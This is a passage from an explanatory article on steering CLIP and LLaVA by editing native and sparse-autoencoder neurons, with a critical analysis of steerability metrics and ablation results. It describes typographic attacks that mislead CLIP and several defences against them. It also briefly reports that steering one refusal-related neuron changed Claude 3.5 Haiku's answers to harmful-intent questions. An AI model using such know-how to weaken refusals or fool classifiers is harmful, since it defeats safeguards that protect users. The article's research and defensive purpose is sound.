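# Steering multimodal AI models by changing selected neurons, and measuring the control gained

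## What a neuron is, and what it means to change one

Neuron steering changes how an artificial neural network behaves by altering the activity of a few of its internal units while it runs. The network's weights, the numbers set during training, do not change. Researchers have applied the method to language models and to multimodal models, which combine text with images or with robot movement. For example, steering can lead a model that describes pictures to mention an object that isn't in the picture, or to leave out one that is.

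An operator can switch an edit to a neuron on for one request and off for the next, which retraining does not allow. Researchers can also use an edit to test a claim about the network. If a unit carries the concept "dog", changing that unit should change how the model handles dogs and leave most of its other behavior the same.

### The parts of a vision-language model

A vision-language model (VLM) takes an image and text as input and produces text. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (Pach et al., 2025) describes how LLaVA, a common and openly available example, works. An encoder turns the image into a list of vectors, roughly one for each small patch of the picture. LLaVA uses the encoder from CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to place images and text in one shared space. A projector then converts each image vector into the format that the language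 model uses for words. The language model receives the converted vectors together with the user's text and writes an answer.

An experimenter can therefore intervene in the encoder or in the language model. Pach and colleagues change only the encoder. This still changes the answer, because everything the language model receives about the picture has passed through the encoder. Vision-language-action models (VLAs) add a component that produces robot movements. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) examines that component in two VLAs, π0.5 and GR00T N1.7.

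LLaVA's encoder and its language model are both transformers. A transformer keeps a vector, called the residual stream, for every image patch or word, and its layers add to that vector in turn. Each layer contains an attention block, which moves information between positions, and a feed-forward block, which works on each position separately. Feed-forward blocks hold about two-thirds of a transformer's parameters, according to *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2020).

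### The feed-forward block as a weighted sum

A native neuron is one unit in the hidden layer of a feed-forward block. It multiplies the incoming vector x by its own input weights kᵢ and applies a simple function f, which gives a single number, the activation:

aᵢ = f(x · kᵢ)

One common choice of f is the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Each neuron also has an output vector vᵢ. The block's output is the sum of all the output vectors, each multiplied by its neuron's activation, plus a constant b:

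FF(x) = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₙvₙ + b

Each neuron has a fixed output vector, and only its activation, aᵢ, varies with the input. The neuron can therefore move the residual stream only along the line of that vector, and aᵢ determines how far. Changing a neuron means overwriting aᵢ.

Geva and colleagues tested this picture on a 16-layer text model with 4,096 neurons per layer. For each of 160 sampled neurons, graduate students read the 25 sentence openings that activated it most. The students found at least one recognisable pattern for every neuron, and 3.6 on average. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of a layer's neurons. In at least 68% of cases, the layer's top-scoring word was not the top-scoring word of any single neuron in it. Changing one neuron therefore usually alters only one of hundreds of contributions to the layer's output.

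The same sum shows how an activation affects the output. A language model scores each word w by taking the dot product of the final vector and that word's own vector, e_w. Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022) show in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space* that a contribution aᵢvᵢ therefore multiplies the word's unnormalised probability by exp(aᵢ e_w · vᵢ). If e_w · vᵢ is 0.5, raising the activation from 3 to 10 multiplies the unnormalised probability by e^3.5, or about 33. This calculation ignores how later layers respond to the change. The researchers also increased the weight of only ten output vectors in GPT-2, an early text model, which cut the toxicity of its generated text by almost half.

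Newer language models mostly use a gated version of the block. *Prox* (2026) gives Qwen3, Llama-3 and Mistral as examples. A gated neuron has two sets of input weights, and its activation is a product:

aᵢ = SiLU(x · w_gate) × (x · w_in)

SiLU is a smooth function similar to ReLU. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025) describes the remaining steps, which are unchanged: the product multiplies an output vector, and the result is added to the residual stream. The difference that matters for steering is that the product can be strongly negative. The neuron then adds a negative multiple of its output vector, and doubling its activation doubles that negative contribution.

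### Why one neuron rarely means one thing

Steering would be simple if each neuron stood for one concept, and an early, much-cited finding suggested that some come close. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) reported neurons in CLIP that respond to a subject whether it appears as a photograph, a drawing or a written name. OpenAI's account of the work describes a "Spider-Man" neuron that responds to a picture of a spider, an image of the word "spider" and the comic-book hero, costumed or drawn. Another neuron responds to piggy banks and to the string "$$$". The researchers made that neuron fire by adding text to an image of a dog, and CLIP classified the dog as a piggy bank. Because this attack changed the model's input, it may have affected many other neurons as well.

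The version of CLIP in that study was a convolutional network, an older design without the feed-forward blocks described above. It could often recognise that a photograph came from San Francisco, but the researchers found no San Francisco unit, a limit that is still relevant. They suspected that the information lay along a direction, meaning a particular combination of many units, or in some more complicated shape.

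Many units respond to several unrelated things. Pach and colleagues show one in CLIP that fires for objects ranging from cellphones to rulers. Such a unit is called polysemantic, while a monosemantic unit responds to a single concept. A common explanation for polysemantic units is superposition, which *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes as a network representing more features than it has dimensions. A two-dimensional space has room for only two perpendicular directions, so a third concept must overlap with at least one of the others.

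Overlap can be harmless if concepts rarely occur together. Shi and colleagues give the example of three concepts stored in a plane, with their directions 120 degrees apart. When only one concept is present, with strength t, reading along the three directions gives t, −t/2 and −t/2. A ReLU sets the negative values to zero and recovers the right answer exactly. But when all three are present with equal strength, their vectors sum to zero, which is the same result as when none is present. Overlap also means that steering along one concept's direction changes the readings of the concepts it overlaps with.

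A neuron can be polysemantic without superposition. Suppose two concepts lie along perpendicular directions, each at 45 degrees to the axes of two neurons. Each neuron then responds to both concepts, even though the concepts do not overlap. Changing either neuron alone would affect both concepts, but changing the two together in the right proportion would steer only one.

### Sparse autoencoders

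A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small separate network that tries to find such combinations. Researchers record a layer's activity, a vector h, on many inputs. They then train the SAE to rewrite each h using a few units from a large dictionary. Its encoder computes the activations of the dictionary's units, and its decoder rebuilds the original vector from them:

z = σ(W h + b)

ĥ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_N d_N + c

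W and b are learned weights, σ is a function such as the ReLU, c is a constant, and dⱼ is the output direction of unit j. These units are SAE neurons, which many papers call features or latents. The dictionary is usually wider than the layer, up to 64 times as wide in experiments by Pach and colleagues.

The classic training objective adds a penalty on activity to the error of the reconstruction:

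‖h − ĥ‖² + λ (|z₁| + |z₂| + … + |z_N|)

A larger λ leaves fewer units active, but the penalty also biases the activations of the remaining units downward. Top-k SAEs avoid the penalty by keeping only the k largest activations for each input and setting the rest to zero. BatchTopK applies the limit across a batch, so a crowded picture can use more units than a plain one. Pach and colleagues use this rule with k set to 20, sometimes combined with a "Matryoshka" design, which requires the first units of the dictionary to give a workable reconstruction without the later ones.

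An SAE neuron and a native neuron have the same form, a variable activation multiplied by a fixed output direction. In *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) compare the two and find that the SAE adds little for language models. In one test, a simple classifier predicted a property of a text from a few neurons. It scored 0.846 on Gemma-2-2B and 0.879 on Llama-3.1-8B with SAE neurons, against 0.827 and 0.876 with native neurons. The test is weak, because networks with random weights reached 0.798 and 0.837.

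Pach and colleagues report a far larger gap in CLIP. Their monosemanticity score measures how similar the images that activate a unit are to one another, giving more weight to stronger activations. The best original unit in each layer scored 0.01. With a BatchTopK SAE no wider than the layer, the best unit scored between 0.57 and 0.73, and with one 64 times wider it scored 1.00. When human raters chose which of two sets of images was more focused on one concept, they agreed with the score 79% of the time. The two studies conflict less than they appear to, because Pach and colleagues compare SAE neurons with coordinates of the residual stream or of the final projection, whereas Ye and colleagues compare them with the hidden units of feed-forward blocks. Pach and colleagues' result therefore does not show that SAE neurons are clearer than native neurons.

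Templeton et al. (2026) trained SAEs with up to 34 million neurons on the activity of Claude 3 Sonnet, an older Anthropic model, using only text. Some of these neurons responded to the same concept in both text and images, and the team could use SAE neurons to steer the model.

### What the SAE leaves out

The reconstruction ĥ is never exact, and the reconstruction error, e = h − ĥ, can be large. The SAEs that Ye and colleagues evaluated accounted for 70% of the variance in a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B and 59% in Llama-3.1-8B. Shi and colleagues cite at least 65% for Claude 3 Sonnet.

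The share of variance a component holds is also a poor guide to how much it affects behaviour. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment that split a concept's vector into two components, the smaller of which held a median of 6% to 7% of the variance. Swapping the smaller component for another concept's brought that other concept into the model's top five outputs in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when the larger component was swapped. An SAE could therefore reconstruct most of a layer's activity and still lose something the model depends on.

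Inserting an SAE can therefore alter a model before anyone steers it. If ĥ replaces h, every later layer receives a slightly different vector, even if no activations are edited. The steering formula of Pach and colleagues decodes the edited activations and passes the result on in place of h, with no term for the error. The fair comparison for such an experiment is the same model with the SAE inserted and nothing steered, because a comparison with the original model would mix the effect of the edit with the effect of the SAE.

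The alternative is to compute the error before the edit and add it back afterwards. Write z′ⱼ for the new activation of unit j and ĥ′ for the reconstruction after the edit. Then

h′ = ĥ′ + e = h + (z′ⱼ − zⱼ) dⱼ

Adding e back ensures that the only direct change to the layer's output is the intended push along dⱼ, which is zero if z′ⱼ equals zⱼ. But if the aim is to remove a concept that the SAE captured only partly, adding e back also restores the part of the concept that the SAE missed.

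### Four interventions

The experiments use four basic operations on an activation a:

- Clamping sets a to a chosen value, whatever it was before.
- Scaling multiplies a by a chosen factor.
- Adding raises or lowers a by a chosen amount.
- Ablating sets a to zero. Some researchers substitute the unit's average activation, a variant known as mean ablation.

The steering strength is the chosen value, factor or amount. In each case, the direct shift in the layer's output is the change in activation multiplied by the neuron's output direction. For example, if an SAE neuron in a two-dimensional layer has activation 3 and output direction (0.6, 0.8), clamping it to 10 raises the activation by 7 and shifts the output by 7 × (0.6, 0.8) = (4.2, 5.6). The table adds the other operations and a second input on which the neuron had an activation of 0.

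| Intervention | Shift if the activation was 3 | Shift if the activation was 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Clamp to 10 | (4.2, 5.6) | (6, 8) |
| Scale by 2 | (1.8, 2.4) | none |
| Add 4 | (2.4, 3.2) | (2.4, 3.2) |
| Ablate | (−1.8, −2.4) | none |

Scaling a neuron's activation can strengthen or weaken a concept that is already present, but it has no effect when the activation is zero. Clamping can add a missing concept, and it changes the activation most on inputs where the concept was absent. The effect also depends on which image positions are changed. Pach and colleagues clamp the chosen neuron to the same value at every position, which inserts the concept across the whole image.

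The example also shows the effect of the error term. Suppose the layer's original output was (5, 1) and the SAE reconstructed it as (4.5, 1.2). Clamping gives (9.2, 6.6) with the error added back and (8.7, 6.8) without it. The difference of (−0.5, 0.2) would be present even without clamping. Clamping also causes interference if a later layer reads an unrelated concept along the direction (1, 0), because it raises that reading by 4.2.

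### Directions, prompts and fine-tuning

A method closely related to neuron interventions adds one vector v to a layer's whole output, h′ = h + βv, where β sets the strength. A simple choice for v is the difference in means, the average activity on inputs that contain a concept minus the average on inputs that do not. Adding to an SAE neuron with the error term restored also adds a multiple of a fixed vector, so the arithmetic is the same, but the vector comes from a different source. Computing a difference in means requires labelled examples of a concept chosen in advance, but it can capture a concept represented only by a combination of neurons, as San Francisco may have been in CLIP. Training an SAE produces directions without labels, and someone must then work out what they represent.

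Prompting changes the text that the model receives without intervening in its internal computation. Fine-tuning changes the weights through further training, so its effects persist until someone restores the old weights. Both scored higher than steering in a 2025 benchmark by Wu and colleagues, reviewed by Shi and colleagues, on the text-only Gemma-2 models. A language model judged fluency, instruction following and the presence of the target concept on a combined scale from 0 to 2. Prompting averaged 0.894, a light form of fine-tuning 0.543, difference-in-means vectors 0.239 and SAE neurons 0.165. Part of the SAE deficit came from the choice of neurons. When Jørgensen and Hansen replaced the automatic labels with supervised selection in 2026, SAE steering came close to the benchmark's fine-tuning score but still trailed prompting.

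### Did the target change, and did anything else?

Every steering experiment has to answer these two questions, and papers combine the answers into formal scores in different ways. Answering the first requires a control, because disturbing a network at random can also change its output. Shi and colleagues describe an example from Marks and colleagues, who worked with a text classifier that guessed people's professions partly from their gender. An annotator picked out 55 SAE neurons that seemed irrelevant to profession, and the researchers ablated them. Accuracy for the worst-served group rose from 24.4% to 76.0%, but it stayed at 24.4% when they ablated 55 randomly chosen neurons instead.

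The second question is about preserved quality, or how well the model still does what the edit was not meant to affect. Anthropic steered 29 features of Claude 3 Sonnet related to social bias and political ideology, using accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, as a proxy for general ability. It found a "sweet spot", a range of steering strengths that largely preserved accuracy for all 29 features. In the benchmark by Wu and colleagues, stronger steering reduced instruction following for every method tested. At earlier layers, it eventually reduced the presence of the target concept as well.

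MMLU is a coarse check because an edit can distort a related concept that the exam doesn't cover without changing the model's score. Some experiments omit even this check. In a preliminary update from November 2025, which Shi and colleagues discuss, Claude 3.5 Haiku answered all 129 questions in a two-choice set correctly. Its accuracy fell to 48.1% when the questions included harmful intent, and steering one refusal-related neuron downward raised it to 93%. That is a large effect on the target behaviour for one neuron, but the update includes no broad test of what else the change did to the model.

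## Steering the CLIP image encoder: how many neurons can be steered

CLIP can label pictures without a language model, which makes its image encoder a simple place to measure steering. Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, steered thousands of SAE neurons in the encoder one at a time and counted how many had a strong, concentrated effect on the label. They also ablated groups of SAE neurons to correct known errors in CLIP's classifications. The count doesn't measure the damage steering does, but the ablation tests measure losses as well as gains.

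### Classifying a picture with 5,000 words

To classify a picture, a user inserts each candidate label into a template to make a sentence such as "A photo of a tabby cat". CLIP's text encoder turns each sentence into a vector in the same space as image vectors, and the predicted label is the one whose vector is closest in direction to the picture's. Researchers call this zero-shot classification because CLIP needs no training examples for the labels.

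Joseph and colleagues used a vocabulary of 5,000 words as the labels. They took the dot product of the picture's vector u with the vector t_v of every word v, and converted the results into probabilities with a softmax:

P(v) = exp(u · t_v) / [exp(u · t₁) + … + exp(u · t₅₀₀₀)]

Each picture therefore has 5,000 probabilities, which add up to 1.

The encoder was ViT-B/32, a 12-layer version of CLIP's image transformer. It processes the image patches and one extra position, the class token, whose final vector represents the whole picture. The residual stream has 768 coordinates at each position. The researchers trained SAEs with 64 times as many neurons (49,152) on the residual stream of each layer. Between 300 and 700 SAE neurons were active on a typical patch, compared with 20 to 50 per token in SAEs for the text model GPT-2.

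To steer an SAE neuron, the researchers clamped its activation to a strength s on all patches, ran the rest of the encoder and calculated new probabilities, P̃(v). They used a strength of 150 for the main count because higher values produced no further change.

In the last layer, which supplied the main results, this levelling-off probably occurs because strong steering outweighs the information from the picture. After that layer, the encoder only normalises the class token's vector h and projects it into the space that images and text share. Clamping adds a multiple of the SAE neuron's output direction d to h. As s grows, that addition becomes much larger than h, so the normalised result depends almost entirely on d and every picture receives nearly the same probabilities. A test at the plateau therefore measures which words CLIP associates with d, not whether a smaller s would add a dragon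 to a street scene and keep the street.

### The scores

Joseph and colleagues defined two scores for a single SAE neuron f. The mean probability change is the average difference between the steered and unsteered probabilities over a set of images I:

ΔP_f = | (1/|I|) Σᵢ (P̃ᵢ − Pᵢ) |

The steerability score, S, squares each difference before averaging:

S_f = | (1/|I|) Σᵢ (P̃ᵢ − Pᵢ)² |

Both formulas lack a step. P̃ᵢ and Pᵢ are lists of 5,000 probabilities, so each formula as printed gives 5,000 numbers, one for each word. To yield a single number, S needs a sum over the vocabulary as well:

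S_f = (1/|I|) Σᵢ Σᵥ (P̃ᵢ(v) − Pᵢ(v))²

A sum for ΔP would have to use the absolute value of each word's change in probability. Otherwise the gains and losses would cancel to zero, because both sets of probabilities add up to 1.

Squaring makes S larger when steering concentrates the probability on a few words. Suppose that steering spreads all of it evenly over n words that had almost none before. Each of those words gains 1/n, so

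S_f ≈ n × (1/n)² = 1/n

The score is near 1 when one word receives almost all the probability, 0.5 when two words share it equally, and 0.1 when ten do. Uneven distributions can produce the same scores. For example, the score is also about 0.1 if one word receives a probability of 0.32 and hundreds of others each receive a small part of the rest.

The 1/n result leaves out the words that lose probability. If CLIP gave "dog" a probability of 0.8 and steering moves everything to "dragon", the score is 1² + 0.8² = 1.64. If steering instead spreads the probability evenly over all 5,000 words, the score is still about 0.64, although no word gains a meaningful amount. S can therefore be high for an SAE neuron that only removes a confident prediction. This was probably uncommon in the published results, since most SAE neurons had low scores even at strength 150.

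Joseph and colleagues use three measures for a whole layer: the average of S, the share of SAE neurons with S above a threshold, and concept coverage. In the results, they describe concept coverage as the part of the vocabulary that steering can reach. But their formula counts the SAE neurons whose score exceeds a second, higher threshold, so it would count "dragon" twice if two neurons both steered to it.

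### What the count found

Of 12,000 SAE neurons sampled from the last layer, 1,322 (11%) scored above 0.10 at strength 150. About 100 of these were "perfectly" steerable, meaning all the probability went to one word. The share scoring above 0.10 was typically between 10% and 15% in the encoder's deeper layers.

The SAE neurons that passed varied in how concentrated their effects were. Steering one moved nearly all the probability to "dragon". Two others had similar values of S but different mean probability changes. One steered precisely to words for trees, while the other, labelled "apache", spread its effect over words related to helicopters, such as "aircraft", "aviation" and "rescue".

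Some SAE neurons with diffuse effects barely changed the probabilities, while others spread them over hundreds or thousands of words. Joseph and colleagues suggest that these SAE neurons may not matter to CLIP's output, or may work only in combination with others. The vocabulary may also lack the right word, in which case the count of steerable neurons is too low. One SAE neuron promoted "sand", "desert", "beach" and "ground" without clearly favoring one, and the researchers suspect that its true concept was missing from the vocabulary.

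### Comparison with the encoder's own units

Joseph and colleagues ran the same test on what they call neurons, which appear to be the 768 coordinates of the residual stream, not native neurons in the feed-forward blocks. They sampled 25% of each kind of unit in the last layer. Steering the sampled coordinates reached about 50 of the 5,000 words, while steering the sampled SAE neurons reached about 550. They conclude that SAE neurons give "much better control over concept space".

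However, the samples differed greatly in size. A quarter of the coordinates is 192, and a quarter of the SAE neurons is about 12,000. The coordinates reached about 26 words per 100 units, more than five times the rate for the SAE neurons, which reached fewer than 5.

Part of that gap comes from the size of the SAE sample, because a large sample is more likely to contain several units that steer to the same word. But 192 SAE neurons drawn at random would include only about 21 with a score above 0.10, and those 21 would have to steer to more than two words each to match the coordinates.

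The paper reports similar proportions of steerable units among the SAE's units and the 768 coordinates, so the SAE's advantage is that it has more units. The larger number is still useful to someone who wants to steer towards a particular concept. At the sampled rate, all 768 coordinates would reach about 200 words at most, while a quarter of the SAE's units reached 550.

The experiment doesn't show how native neurons would compare. It also doesn't show that an SAE neuron gives cleaner control than a coordinate, because S doesn't measure whether the promoted words belong together.

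### Whether the promoted concept is the right one

The score S ignores whether the concepts an SAE neuron promotes are similar. Joseph and colleagues illustrate this problem with the pair "carrot" and "organization". A neuron that split the probability equally between them would score about 0.5, five times the threshold. In a LessWrong post that shares the paper's title, *Steering CLIP's Vision Transformer with Sparse Autoencoders*, the score's developer explains that the team wanted a way to judge an SAE's quality during training. The developer acknowledges the problem and says that the metric has "many flaws".

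The paper's appendix proposes a supplementary score, based on how far the promoted words lie from the average word vector μ:

D_f = Σᵥ P(v|f) ‖v − μ‖

The stated justification assumes that the word vectors are spread evenly over a sphere of radius 1. If they were, μ would be close to zero and every word would lie at a distance of about 1 from it, so D_f would be about 1 for any distribution over words. Averaging the promoted words' vectors before measuring the distance would distinguish neurons that promote similar words from neurons that promote unrelated ones. Two equally probable words would then give 1 if their vectors had the same direction and about 0.71 if they were perpendicular. Joseph and colleagues still report that D_f correlates with their own impression of which SAE neurons were monosemantic or steerable. The real vocabulary is presumably not spread evenly, which may explain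 the correlation.

Neither score measures whether the promoted word matches the concept that the SAE neuron is supposed to represent. An SAE neuron that responds to pictures of cats but steers every picture to "dragon" would still score near 1. Several of the same researchers later tested for this match in *From Noise to Narrative* (Suresh, Joseph and colleagues, 2025). They first labeled each SAE neuron using the images that activated it most. They then added a multiple of the SAE neuron's output direction while the encoder processed 32 neutral images that did not normally activate that neuron. They called the SAE neuron steerable only if CLIP's top prediction switched to the neuron's label on all 32 images.

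Some SAE neurons passed this test, particularly in the early and middle layers. The encoder had the same ViT-B/32 design as the one in the April 2025 paper, but Suresh and colleagues trained these SAEs on its responses to pure noise and could identify only concepts that appear in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Both restrictions make the proportions in the two papers hard to compare, so this result is not a replication of the earlier count.

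No independent group appears to have repeated the original count, and the paper doesn't seem to have been revised. *Beyond Interpretability* (2025) describes a related steering method that strengthens SAE neurons already active on a given image. With ViT-L/14, a larger version of CLIP, the method improved zero-shot accuracy on all three datasets tested, though by less than with ViT-B/16. That study measured classification accuracy, so it doesn't show how many individual SAE neurons would pass a steerability test.

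### Suppressing misleading cues

Joseph and colleagues also tested whether ablating SAE neurons could stop CLIP from relying on cues that should not affect its answer. On CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, CLIP had to classify gender without being misled by blond hair. On Waterbirds, a set of images of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, it had to tell waterbirds from landbirds regardless of the background.

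Each group is a combination of the correct answer and the misleading cue, such as blond men or waterbirds on land. Overall accuracy can hide a failure on one group, so the researchers also reported accuracy for the group on which CLIP did worst.

The researchers selected SAE neurons by comparing average activations. For CelebA, they selected an SAE neuron if its average activation was higher on blond than on non-blond people by at least a margin τ. They tried many values of τ for each layer, ablating the selected SAE neurons and measuring accuracy on a validation set each time. Under a strict rule, they chose the τ that gave the best overall and worst-group accuracy. Under a relaxed rule, they prioritized worst-group accuracy and let accuracy in the other groups fall by up to 4%. They then measured the effect on separate test images. The table gives the best worst-group result under each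 rule.

| Dataset | Rule | Layer | Worst-group accuracy | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | No ablation | – | 77.78% | 92.78% |
| CelebA | Strict | 7 | 81.11% | 93.61% |
| CelebA | Relaxed | 9 | 86.67% | 94.72% |
| Waterbirds | No ablation | – | 22.43% | 68.81% |
| Waterbirds | Strict | 2 | 24.61% | 68.99% |
| Waterbirds | Relaxed | 5 | 36.60% | 70.07% |

The paper's main table lists an overall accuracy of 71.95% beside the strict Waterbirds result of 24.61%, but the appendix shows that the two figures come from different SAEs. The SAE with 71.95% overall accuracy had a worst-group accuracy of 21.65%, slightly below the baseline.

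The gains under the strict rule are only a few images. The CelebA percentages all fit a test set of 720 images, with 180 in the worst group. If those sizes are right, ablation raised the number of correct answers from 140 to 146 in the worst group and from 668 to 674 overall, so the total for the other groups did not change. The Waterbirds figures fit a worst group of 642 images, which would mean 14 more correct answers in that group.

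The relaxed rule had much larger effects. On Waterbirds it corrected about 91 more pictures in the worst group, and overall accuracy rose despite the losses the rule allowed. Worst-group accuracy was still only 36.6%, below the 50% expected from random guessing between two classes. On CelebA the relaxed rule beat the strict one on both measures, although the strict rule was meant to find the best combination, so choices made on the validation images evidently did not always carry over to the test images.

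The controls support the choice of SAE neurons, at least on CelebA. Under the strict rule, ablating random SAE neurons left worst-group accuracy at 77.78% in every layer. Ablating residual-stream coordinates, selected in the same way as the SAE neurons, raised it to 78.89% at best. This second comparison slightly favours the SAEs, because the researchers report the best of up to five SAEs for each layer but had only one set of coordinates to try. The gains amount to a few images, so the extra attempts could account for some of the difference.

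On Waterbirds, ablating coordinates changed nothing in any layer, which suggests the search found no set worth ablating. The SAEs improved worst-group accuracy in only five of the twelve layers under the strict rule.

The random ablations also help to rule out an effect of inserting the SAE, because accuracy stayed exactly at the baseline in most of these runs. Replacing the layer's activity with an imperfect reconstruction would likely have changed accuracy, so the researchers probably added the reconstruction error back.

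Joseph and colleagues suggest that diffuse cues such as backgrounds are easier to separate in early layers, before they mix with other information, while local cues such as blond hair are easier to separate in later layers. They base this on one dataset for each kind of cue. *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings* (2025), a later paper, describes a different method that removes background concepts from CLIP's final image vector. This raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by 22.6% and reduced the accuracy gap by 17.8%. Background information was therefore still separable at the end of the encoder, even though Joseph and colleagues gained little from ablating SAE neurons in the last layers.

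Removing a background cue does not require an SAE either. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026) splits CLIP's weight matrices into components called singular vectors and sets those related to backgrounds to zero. It reports that this improves both overall and worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds.

### Suppressing written words

Because CLIP can read, text added to a photograph can also override what the photograph shows. For example, added text can make CLIP classify a picture of a dog as a piggy bank. Researchers call this a typographic attack.

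Joseph and colleagues looked for SAE neurons that respond to writing by adding text to copies of images from ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. They selected the SAE neurons in the last layer whose average activation was at least 1 higher on the copies with text than on the originals. They then added any SAE neuron whose output direction had a cosine similarity above 0.2 with that of a neuron already selected. The final set contained 495 of the 49,152 SAE neurons, or about 1%. Ablating them reduced ordinary ImageNet accuracy by 0.7 percentage points.

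The researchers compared this with Defense-Prefix (Azuma and Matsui, 2023), which learns an extra token and inserts it before each class name, so it changes only the input to CLIP's text encoder. The two defences work on different encoders, and a user can combine them. The table gives accuracy on three sets of attacked images, the last from Materzyńska and colleagues.

| Defence | RTA-100 | PAINT | Materzyńska |
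|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 63% | 54% |
| Defense-Prefix | 73% | 66% | 83% |
| SAE ablation | 72% | 67% | 79% |
| Both | 73% | 67% | 88% |

The abstract's claim of state-of-the-art performance against typographic attacks holds for SAE ablation combined with Defense-Prefix. The combination was best or joint best on all three sets, but it beat the better of the two separate defences only on the Materzyńska set. SAE ablation alone beat Defense-Prefix by one point on PAINT, but trailed it by one point on RTA-100 and by four on the Materzyńska set.

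SAE ablation still had a large effect compared with no defence, particularly on the Materzyńska set, where accuracy rose by 25 points. Unlike the CelebA and Waterbirds tests, this comparison had no control that ablated 495 random SAE neurons. The 0.7-point loss on ImageNet also measures only part of the possible damage, because classifying those photographs rarely requires reading. A model could keep most of its accuracy there and lose much of its ability to read a road sign or a product label.

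### Attention heads as an alternative target

Later defences have intervened on attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention block. In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) trained simple classifiers to predict the written word from the class token's vector at each layer. The classifiers' accuracy was low in the early layers, rose sharply in the second half of the encoder and exceeded 99% at the end. Attention blocks added information about the word, while feed-forward blocks tended to reduce it.

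Hufe and colleagues then ranked the heads by how much of the class token's attention to the image fell on patches containing text. They went down the ranking and blocked each head from writing to the class token if doing so improved accuracy under attack. They ended the process before accuracy on ordinary ImageNet-100 images had fallen by a full percentage point. In the end, they blocked at most 10.1% of a model's heads.

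On the smallest model Hufe and colleagues tested, their method raised accuracy by 12 points on RTA-100, 15 on PAINT and 31 on the Materzyńska set. The corresponding gains from SAE ablation were 6, 4 and 25 points. The unprotected models started from different accuracies, so this is only a rough comparison. Hufe and colleagues also compared their method with Defense-Prefix on a larger model, ViT-L. Their method scored higher on two of the three sets, but on the Materzyńska set it reached 61%, against 83% for Defense-Prefix.

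Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, have since used a sparse dictionary to find the attention heads that process writing, though they did not steer the dictionary's units. They trained a network similar to an SAE, with a separate encoder for each head. The images that most strongly activate an object unit tend to look alike, while those that most strongly activate a writing unit have little in common except text. They used this difference, along with a measure of how strongly text patches drive each unit, to identify the heads. They then redirected the class token's attention in those heads away from the image patches.

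Their comparison averages accuracy over five CLIP models:

| Defence | Ordinary images | RTA-100 | PAINT | Materzyńska |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.5% | 55.1% | 55.1% | 45.6% |
| Defense-Prefix | 81.4% | 63.6% | 67.8% | 67.8% |
| Hufe and colleagues | 81.3% | 66.1% | 70.9% | 63.7% |
| Liu and colleagues, text-patch measure | 81.1% | 70.8% | 71.6% | 75.8% |
| Liu and colleagues, image-similarity measure | 80.5% | 69.9% | 70.9% | 82.4% |

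A variant that intervenes only when a head is unusually active on a particular image further reduced the accuracy lost on ordinary images. With the image-similarity measure, that loss fell from 1.0 point to 0.2, but accuracy on the Materzyńska set dropped from 82.4% to 76.8%.

Liu and colleagues leave SAE ablation out of this comparison, citing the limited availability of its code, although Joseph and colleagues had announced a release of both code and trained SAEs. From the published figures, Liu and colleagues infer that SAE steering levels off at about the performance of Defense-Prefix. That inference is based on one CLIP model and one set of 495 SAE neurons, and confirming it would require a direct comparison on the same models.

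Hufe and colleagues point out that their approach protects the class token, but vision-language models such as LLaVA also use the vectors of the individual patches. A word written in the image can still reach the language model through those vectors.

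## Making a vision-language model report something that is not in the image

Clamping an SAE neuron in CLIP can change both the labels CLIP assigns and the sentences a vision-language model writes. Pach and colleagues tested this in LLaVA by inserting concepts that a picture lacked and removing concepts it contained. Sentences show more side effects than labels do, because a reader can see whether the model still follows its prompt and describes the rest of the picture. Pach and colleagues suggest using their monosemanticity score to select neurons for steering.

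### Computing the monosemanticity score

The score uses a large set of images that played no part in training the SAE. For one neuron, the calculation has four steps:

1. A separate image encoder turns each picture into a vector. The cosine similarity sₙₘ between two vectors measures how alike pictures n and m are. Pach and colleagues mainly use DINOv2, an encoder trained without labels.
2. The neuron's activations are rescaled so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1: ãₙ = (aₙ − min a) / (max a − min a).
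3. Each pair of pictures receives a weight, rₙₘ = ãₙ × ãₘ, which is large only if both pictures activate the neuron strongly.
4. The score is the weighted average similarity over all pairs of different pictures: MS = Σ rₙₘ sₙₘ / Σ rₙₘ.

For example, a set of pictures might include two of parrots and one of a ruler. Neuron 1's rescaled activations are 1 and 0.8 on the parrots and 0.2 on the ruler. Neuron 2's are 1 on the first parrot, 0.2 on the second and 0.8 on the ruler. Both neurons' activations are 0 on the other pictures in the set, so pairs that include those pictures have no weight.

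| Pair | Similarity | Weight for neuron 1 | Weight for neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parrot 1 and parrot 2 | 0.9 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Parrot 1 and ruler | 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Parrot 2 and ruler | 0.1 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

Neuron 1 scores (0.72 + 0.02 + 0.016) / 1.16, or about 0.65. Neuron 2 scores only (0.18 + 0.08 + 0.016) / 1.16, or about 0.24, because its largest weight falls on a parrot and a ruler.

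To compare the score with human judgment, the researchers put 1,000 questions to 71 people on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. For each question, people saw two grids, each containing the 16 images that most activated one neuron, and chose the grid whose images looked more alike and focused on the same thing. Three people answered each question, and the researchers used the majority answer.

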